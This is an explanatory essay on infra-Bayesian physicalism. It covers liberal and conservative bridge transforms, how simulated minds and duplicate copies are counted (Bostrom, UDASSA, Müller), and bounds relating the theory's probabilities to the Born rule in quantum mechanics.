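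The first is that a contribution gives weight to (*y*, α) only if *y* is in α. The second, as in the bridge transform, allows any change to the outputs of programs that is consistent with α. For a map *s* from Γ to itself, let

$$\omega_s(y',\alpha)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\omega(y,\alpha) & \text{if } y'\in\alpha\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If ω is in Λ, then ω_s must be in Λ for every map *s*.

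Suppose there are three computational universes, numbered 1 to 3. The first condition forbids the pair (3, {1, 2}), in which universe 3 is correct but the physical world has ruled it out. The second requires that if Λ allows (1, {1, 2, 3}), it also allows (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}), because the physical world rules out none of the three universes. Λ may allow (1, {1}) alone, since the world then fixes every output. An agent therefore can't know that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the world computes 7 × 9 somewhere.

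Some programs have to run together. If the world runs S exactly when another program P returns 0, then anyone who knows whether S is running also knows whether P returns 0. The world must therefore run P as well if P has only two possible outputs, but it may realise P only partly if there are more. Two logically equivalent programs must either both run or both not run.

None of this requires downward closure, so a computationalist hypothesis can make the agent certain that a program isn't running. Ogren also shows that mixing computationalist hypotheses with fixed probabilities gives another computationalist hypothesis, as does taking what several of them have in common. He counts this as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

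### The conservative bridge transform

An agent that starts from a physical theory still needs to turn it into a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren calls the original operation the *liberal* bridge transform and defines a *conservative* one in four steps:

1. Apply the liberal transform to the joint belief Θ.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions. In these, one can't add weight, or move any to a larger α, without leaving Br(Θ).
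3. Change the outputs in these contributions with every map *s*, and discard any weight that contradicts α.
4. Add all weighted averages and limits of the results, and everything obtained by lowering their weights.

The second step is the most important. A larger α means that the world fixes fewer facts, so in a maximal contribution the world fixes no more than it has to. Kosoy interprets the new transform as assuming that a program doesn't run unless Θ contains a reason why it must. The third step restores possibilities that the second may have removed, so that the result meets the second condition on computationalist hypotheses.

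For the agent at the computer, when the screen is blank, the largest possible α contains two universes. The agent's program returns "off" in both, but S returns 0 in one and 1 in the other. The liberal transform also allowed smaller sets, in which something hidden fixes the output of S. The second step removes them, so the agent is now certain that the world doesn't run S if the computer is off.

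| Transform | Agent's preference | Loss with computer on | Loss with computer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Wants S to run | 0 | 10 |
| Liberal | Wants S not to run | 10 | 10 |
| Conservative | Wants S to run | 0 | 10 |
| Conservative | Wants S not to run | 10 | 0 |

The agent that wants S not to run will now switch the computer off. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, given a suitable choice of physical states and joint belief. Applying the transform to a belief that is already a computationalist hypothesis leaves the belief unchanged.

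### Learning an output can make a program run

The conservative transform no longer respects refinement. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. We can think of the example as an empty box and a program that returns either 1 or 2. One agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, and another is certain that it is 1. The table lists the pairs (*y*, α) that each transform allows.

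| Belief about the output | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Completely uncertain | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Certain that it is 1 | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

The uncertain agent's belief includes every possibility, so the certain agent's belief is narrower. Under the liberal transform, the second row's results are also a subset of the first's. Under the conservative transform, the two rows have no results in common. The uncertain agent is sure the program isn't running. If it adopts the narrower belief, it becomes sure the program is running, although there is still just one physical state.

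Under the liberal transform, the uncertain agent still considers it possible that the program is running, so adopting the narrower belief only rules out alternatives. But with the conservative transform, adopting that belief makes the agent reverse a conclusion it held with certainty.

More physical detail can have the same effect. If a hypothesis describes the laptop only as a gray box, the conservative transform makes the agent certain that S isn't running there. When the agent adopts a finer hypothesis that describes the laptop's memory, it becomes certain that S is running. Before that change, an agent that wants S not to run could therefore ignore a laptop that is running it.

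The agent has some protection against this, because its prior covers many hypotheses with different kinds of physical states. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.98 to a hypothesis in which a switched-off computer does nothing and 0.02 to one in which a hidden chip keeps running S. Switching off then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, compared with 10 for leaving the computer on. The agent now treats hidden computations as a small risk, whereas under the liberal transform it had to assume the worst about them in every hypothesis.

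This seems a good tradeoff for an agent whose preferences should resemble ours. The original agent was never wrongly certain that a program wasn't running, but it had no reason to stop any program. The revised agent can have such a reason, but its caution depends on how much weight its prior gives to detail it can't see, and nobody has specified that prior.

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a fact about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't, because no observation excludes every hidden process. This limits the guarantees one can hope to prove for an agent that wants some programs not to run. Such an agent may do well on average according to its prior without doing well in every world consistent with what it has seen.

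### Simulated minds

An AI that simulates people to predict how they will react to its plans might harm the simulated minds. Researchers call this harm *mindcrime*. Under the original theory, the agent couldn't act on an objection to mindcrime. The conservative transform lets it treat such a simulation in its own processor as a drawback of thinking.

The agent can still make predictions. Ogren points out that the agent can know something about a computation's result without the world running all of it. Suppose a detailed simulation would return the exact state of every neuron in a person whom a plan has hurt. The agent could use a rough rule to predict only that the plan would be painful. The set α would still contain many universes with different neural details, so the world would have realised the simulation only in part. The designers would have to decide how much loss to assign to a partly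 realised mind, because the transform doesn't determine that loss.

The agent couldn't avoid the loss by rewriting the simulation in different code, because when a program runs, every logically equivalent program runs too. But if its designers built the simulation's exact output into its prior, it would count the person's pain as realised even if no computer had ever run the simulation. This is the empty box counterexample again. It seems wrong for a theory of harm, because storing a description of someone's pain is not obviously the same as causing it.

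### Looking for axioms

Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. A uniqueness proof would give more confidence in one of the existing definitions, or might lead to a better one. His post doesn't offer such a list. It also leaves open whether the theory's results about quantum mechanics hold under the conservative transform, since several of their proofs use the monotonicity principle.

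The laptop example already limits which axioms the list can contain. If a transform counts S as realised whenever the physical state reveals S's output, and also respects refinement by physical detail, it must allow that S may be running in the gray box, because a finer description could reveal S's output there. The same argument applies to any program and any coarse description, as long as the agent's beliefs allow for such a finer description. A transform with both properties therefore can't make the agent certain that a program isn't running in a box that shows no sign of it. To allow that certainty, the axioms would have to drop refinement or replace it with a weaker condition, such as a rule about which kinds of hidden detail the agent may ignore.

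## What if the world contains several copies of the agent's computation?

Suppose two computers run the same program on the same inputs, and the program is a mind. We could say there are two minds with identical experiences, or one mind that two machines produce. The choice matters for belief, because an agent that counts copies will think it is probably in a world with many of them. It also matters for value, because we have to decide whether a pain is twice as bad when two computers compute it.

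### Slowly splitting a computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that the two computers produce two experiences. One of his reasons is that if duplicates did not add experiences, nobody could create or prevent an experience in a universe large enough to contain every possible one. The same experience would exist elsewhere anyway.

Counting copies is difficult when one computer gradually becomes two. Suppose a computer's wires are so thick that either half of each wire could carry the signal alone. A technician puts a thin layer of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, then thickens it until no current crosses. The two halves have the same voltages throughout, so the machine's behavior never changes. There is one computer at the start and two at the end, but no obvious moment when the second mind appears. Bostrom concluded from cases like this that the number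 of identical experiences can be a fraction. This avoids a sudden jump, but we would still need a rule for determining the fraction.

The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same difficulty for belief. In the version in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024), Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday, and a potion then makes her forget that day. If the coin landed tails, she wakes again on Tuesday. Some people say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3 because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

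### Weighing copies by their addresses

UDASSA replaces the count with a weight. Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed it in online discussions, and Paul Christiano later wrote an exposition. The name combines the "universal distribution", which is a simplicity prior over the outputs of programs, with the "absolute self-selection assumption", that an agent should reason as if it had been drawn at random from all momentary states of observers. If *s* is such a state, including its memories and current readings, its weight is

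$$W(s)=\sum_{q\text{ outputs }s}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A typical program *q* computes a world and then reads *s* from one place in it. The address of that place takes bits to specify, just as a bridge hypothesis does. The weight of *s* can serve as the probability of being in that state, or as a measure of how much the state matters.

Suppose it takes 40 bits to locate a robot on a pedestal, in a world whose laws we hold fixed. The robot then has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. Suppose it also takes 40 bits to locate a warehouse that contains 1,024 robots in the same state as the first. Picking out one of them takes another 10 bits, so each has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their total weight is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, the same as that of the single robot.

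The number of copies can still matter. If the 1,024 robots stood in unrelated places that each took 40 bits to describe, their total weight would be 2⁻³⁰. Sleeping Beauty's probability for heads likewise depends on how her awakenings are addressed. If the shortest address is "when she wakes", it takes an extra bit after tails to specify which awakening, so heads and tails have equal weight and she should answer 1/2. If the shortest addresses are "Monday" and "Tuesday", which are equally long whatever the coin does, tails has twice the weight and she should answer 1/3.

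The split computer is easier. Suppose a program needs *b* bits to find the computer and read the voltages averaged across each wire, and one more bit to read only the left half or only the right half. The three programs have a total weight of

$$2^{-b}+2^{-(b+1)}+2^{-(b+1)}=2\times2^{-b}$$

All three work both before the technician starts and afterwards, because the two halves still have the same voltages and so does their average. The total therefore stays constant as the insulation thickens, so we don't have to decide when one mind became two.

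However, UDASSA gives more weight to larger machines. If it takes 300 bits to locate a cubic millimeter, it takes about 297 bits to locate a region eight times as large. A mind running on thick wires could therefore get eight times as much weight as the same mind running on thin ones, even though most people would not think that thicker wires make a pain worse.

The weights also depend on the language in which we write the programs. Switching to a language that shortens one address by 10 bits relative to another multiplies its relative weight by 1,024. For ordinary hypotheses, evidence eventually outweighs such a difference. But identical copies get identical readings, so no evidence can correct their relative weights. If the weights measure value, an arbitrary choice of language would permanently affect how much each copy matters.

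UDASSA does better with *Boltzmann brains*, brains that form by chance in the random motion of particles and last only a moment. Some cosmological theories predict that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, which suggests that an agent should expect to be one. Suppose a universe contains *M* equally describable chance arrangements, and one in 2ⁿ of them matches an agent's *n*-bit memory. Then *M*/2ⁿ brains match, and each one's address contributes a factor of 1/*M*. Their total weight is about 2⁻ⁿ, however large *M* is. An ordinary brain whose laws and address together take far fewer than *n* bits has much more weight.

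In his thesis, Allan Randall (2014) applies similar ideas to quantum mechanics. He starts from Sleeping Beauty and uses Solomonoff's approach to explain how an observer's place in the world bears on quantum probabilities. He argues that the one unjustified assumption in an existing proof of the standard rule for those probabilities is harmless within his framework.

### Starting from the observer

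UDASSA still computes worlds and then finds observers in them. The physicist Markus Müller starts from the observer and doesn't assume a world. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), he imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and run it in a simulation. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up there. The doctor, a committed physicalist, laughs at her and says that there is a person now, there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is nothing else to know.

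No outside experiment could answer the patient's question. The simulated person will say she has just woken from her deathbed, whether the patient's experience continues or a replica with her memories has taken her place. A physicalist can conclude that the question is meaningless, but Müller objects that this leaves the patient without guidance when she needs it.

In *Law without law*, Müller proposes a single postulate: universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next. These chances depend only on the observer's own state, not on which objects contain that state or how many there are. Müller thus replaces the laws of the world with universal induction, which in Solomonoff's theory is a method for predicting a world that already exists. The 2024 version of the proposal has two postulates and allows several mathematical formulations.

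Müller proves that, in the long run, observers will seem to live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws, so their experiences need not resemble a private dream. Roughly, this is because universal induction favors simple continuations, and a sequence of experiences with a simple continuation looks like the product of simple laws.

Copies then have no effect on what to expect. Müller concludes that nobody should bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many exist, and that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' experiences. On his theory, the chances of a simulated person's next state don't depend on the computer, so switching it off only stops us from seeing that person. This second conclusion is very hard to accept, which counts against the theory. The proof about external worlds is no evidence for it, because we would also see simple laws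 if there really were an external world.

### One fact, any number of runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps the external world but doesn't count copies either. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. The agent locates itself by the histories on which the world runs its code, and a second run on the same history doesn't change α, the record of what the world fixes. So the thickness of the wires and the technician's insulation make no difference.

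An extra copy of a computation can matter if it makes it more likely that at least one copy exists. Suppose a computer has a 0.1 probability of failing before it runs a program. With one computer, the program runs with probability 0.9. With two computers that fail independently, the probability that at least one runs the program is 0.99.

Copies can also matter because they affect the outcome. Suppose that whenever Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket for £0.40 that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. Her program receives the same input each time, so she follows the same policy at every awakening.

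| Rule | Gain after heads | Gain after tails | Average gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket counts | £0.60 | −£0.80 | −£0.10 |
| Only Monday's ticket counts | £0.60 | −£0.40 | £0.10 |

If she cares about money, she should refuse under the first rule and buy under the second. She can work this out without deciding whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3. The physicalist agent compares policies in the same way. Müller's patient likewise has to decide how much she wants the simulation to run, and the theory doesn't separately determine whether she will wake up in it.

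An agent can still care about the number of copies if its loss refers to a larger computation that contains them. The loss function for Conway's Game of Life counted five identical gliders as five because it referred to the history of the whole grid. A similar loss could refer to a program that simulates a city and count each of the identical minds in it. The designers would then have to define what counts as one mind, so the split computer would raise the same problem as before.

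Bostrom's argument about a very large universe also applies to the selfish loss in the original theory, which depends only on the best history that the world realises. Suppose a robot can pay to enter a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If some copy of the robot wins, the copies that don't win have no effect on the loss, so the robot would enter at almost any price.

This question matters because some physicists interpret quantum mechanics to mean that every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe.

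### A robot with a quantum particle

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a *superposition* of two states, such as 0 and 1. Each state has a number called an *amplitude*, and the *Born rule* says that the probability of a result is the square of the amplitude's size. According to the *Copenhagen interpretation*, the superposition collapses to a single result when someone measures it. In the *many-worlds interpretation*, there is no collapse, and the observer also enters a superposition, with one branch for each result.

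*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* studies an agent that consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, the agent observes its environment, writes the observation and its action on the tape, and carries out the action. The agent and environment evolve together without collapse.

Suppose the particle is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and a robot reads it and then moves left or right without disturbing it. Let *a* be the robot's response to 0 and *b* its response to 1. After one step, the joint state is

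$$\Psi_{ab}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(\lvert 0;\,0,a\rangle+\lvert 1;\,1,b\rangle\Big)$$

In each term, the first symbol is the particle's state and the other two are the entries on the tape. Here the computational universe contains only the robot's four possible policies, and the robot has complete Knightian uncertainty about which one it follows.

In this model, a physical state lists the result of every possible measurement on the robot and particle together. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately. Many of these measurements can't be made together, and quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for their results, so the model allows every possible correlation between those results.

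The bridge transform then gives the upper probability that a history is *not* realised. The paper shows that this does not always equal 1 minus the history's Born probability, and that the robot can exist in two branches at once. We would expect neither if only one result ever occurred.

### Why both claims fail

To find out how the robot responds to 0, we could read its tape. Half the time, the tape would show its response to 0, and the rest of the time only its response to 1. But we could also measure the robot and the particle jointly, and the paper gives a joint measurement with two results, A and B, that depends more strongly on the response to 0.

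| Measurement | Result | Probability if the response to 0 is "left" | Probability if it is "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tape | 0, left | 1/2 | 0 |
| | 0, right | 0 | 1/2 |
| | 1 and the response to it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Joint measurement | A | 2/3 | 0 |
| | B | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose the robot's response is "left". A lemma in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* turns the bridge transform's condition into inequalities to check for each result. If the world doesn't fix the response to 0, it must be possible to change that response without contradicting α. Result A never occurs when the response is "right", so the weight on "not realised" can include at most the 1/3 that belongs to B. The upper probability that the world doesn't realise the robot's reading of 0 is therefore at most 1/3, whereas the Copenhagen interpretation gives 1/2. With the most revealing measurements, the upper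 probability falls to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

The same robot also refutes the claim that there is only one copy. This time the joint measurement has three results:

| Response to 0, response to 1 | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right, left | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot always goes left, so the first result is certain. If the world fails to realise at least one of the two readings, α must contain one of the other three policies. Under those policies, the first result has probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The upper probability that at least one reading is missing is therefore at most 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/2. If there could be only one copy, this upper probability would be 1.

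The paper calls the theory a form of many-worlds interpretation because copies that have made different observations can exist together, and nothing collapses. In a comment on the post, Kosoy adds that only some of the branches exist, according to a definite probability distribution, whereas all of them exist in the usual many-worlds interpretation.

To make the joint measurements, someone would have to control the robot and the particle as a single quantum system, and no laboratory is close to being able to do this with a robot of ordinary size. In the theory, the results of these measurements are part of the physical state even if nobody ever performs them. Someone who thinks that unperformed measurements have no results will reject the model because of this assumption.

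### How far can the probabilities differ?

The paper's main theorem limits the disagreement. Let *p* be the Born probability of an event, which is a set of complete histories, and let *u* be the upper probability that the world realises none of them. Then

$$1-\sqrt{p(2-p)}\;\le\;u\;\le\;1-p$$

We get the upper bound by considering only measurements of the tape. For the lower bound, we compare two policies that differ only in branches belonging to the event. Their quantum states have an overlap of 1 − *p*, which limits how well any measurement can distinguish them. The total variation distance between the results is at most √(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = √(*p*(2 − *p*)).

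| Born probability of the event | Lowest possible *u* | Highest possible *u*, as in the Copenhagen interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.564 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

A very unlikely event therefore almost certainly contains no copy of the agent. Suppose the robot measures 1,000 fresh particles, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability that fewer than 40% or more than 60% are 0 is less than 1 in 100 million, so *u* is at least 0.9998. The robot will almost certainly have no copies whose records differ that much from the Born rule. Kosoy reports that, when the branches no longer interfere with each other, any statistical test an agent can run will, for every copy, confirm the Copenhagen probabilities in the limit.

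For a single gamble, the agreement is much weaker. If a quantum lottery has a winning probability of 0.001, the bounds allow the selfish robot to treat the chance that a winning copy exists as anything from 0.001 to 0.045. When *p* is small, the upper end of this range is about √(2*p*), which for a one-in-a-million lottery is about 1,400 times the Born probability. The theorem therefore prevents the robot from treating every lottery as a certain win, but the robot could still pay far too much for a ticket.

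For the particle that starts in an equal superposition, suppose reading 0 causes no loss and reading 1 causes a loss of 1. The Copenhagen expected loss is 0.5. The selfish physicalist loss is 1 only if no copy reads 0, so its expected value is at most 1/3. If the robot reads the same undisturbed particle 100 times, every reading matches the first, so the expected total is 50 for the Copenhagen loss and at most about 33 for the selfish physicalist loss.

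The difference matters less if the robot can recover from bad luck. The paper proves that if an agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, and its observations fully reveal the environment's state, the lowest achievable losses under the two interpretations differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. The best long-run policies also agree when the first observation confines the agent to one part of its environment. A selfish physicalist would then behave normally over a long life but might gamble recklessly on a single irreversible event.

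Two further features are hard to interpret. The exact claims seem to become true when the agent has very many possible actions, though nobody has proved this. If so, the chance that a second copy exists depends partly on how many actions the agent could have taken but didn't. Branches can also seem to disappear, because an agent may be more likely to exist partway through a history than at the end of any continuation of it. In the Copenhagen interpretation, these two probabilities are always equal.

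### Wigner's friend and other objections

The interpretations also differ on what happens when someone else measures the agent. In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend in a sealed lab measures a particle in an equal superposition, and Wigner then measures the whole lab. Suppose the friend acts the same way whatever she sees. Without collapse, the lab ends up in a particular superposition, and a check by Wigner for that state is certain to succeed. But if the friend thinks her measurement collapsed the state, she will expect his check to succeed only half the time.

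The paper turns this into a choice by making the friend's loss depend on what Wigner observes. A friend who believes in collapse then chooses a different policy from one who believes the lab evolves without collapse. The second friend's policy is better under the physicalist loss. In Kosoy's view, this is an advantage over the Copenhagen interpretation, under which Wigner and his friend have contradictory beliefs.

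One commenter replies that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse occurred, not about what either of them measures. The Copenhagen interpretation is then still consistent if we use it only to predict observations. This seems right as long as the friend doesn't apply the collapse rule to her own lab when she predicts Wigner's result. If she does, she predicts a probability of 1/2 where Wigner predicts 1, and repeating the experiment could show which of them is wrong.

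The same commenter disputes Kosoy's complaint that the many-worlds interpretation has no rule for probabilities. Amplitudes already provide weights for a superposition whose parts can still interfere. The commenter agrees that it's less clear whether branches have weights once they have separated for good. These are the branches that matter for a robot deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket.

Another reader asked how a theory built from probabilities could represent interference. Kosoy answered that no theorem forbids describing quantum phenomena with random hidden variables. Bell's theorem excludes only local ones, whose influences never travel faster than light. She thinks Bell's theorem doesn't apply to her theory, which uses sets of distributions and allows several worlds to coexist, but she doesn't know whether her theory is local.

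The toy model also assumes some of what a physicalist theory should explain. It divides the universe into an agent and an environment from the start and stipulates how the physics depends on the agent's policy. A fuller model would derive this dependence from an account of how the agent came to exist in that universe. The paper calls this account a "theory of origin" and describes it only informally.

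Last, the commenter objects to Kosoy's claim that information about computations is all there is. The commenter argues that the same information can take different forms, and that reading the label on a bottle is not the same as drinking the wine. If that is right, a stored record and a running mind could realise the same facts about a program and still differ in whether anyone feels pain. The fact that a second copy makes no difference in the theory would then be a poor guide to Bostrom's question, because α would leave out the experiences he was counting.
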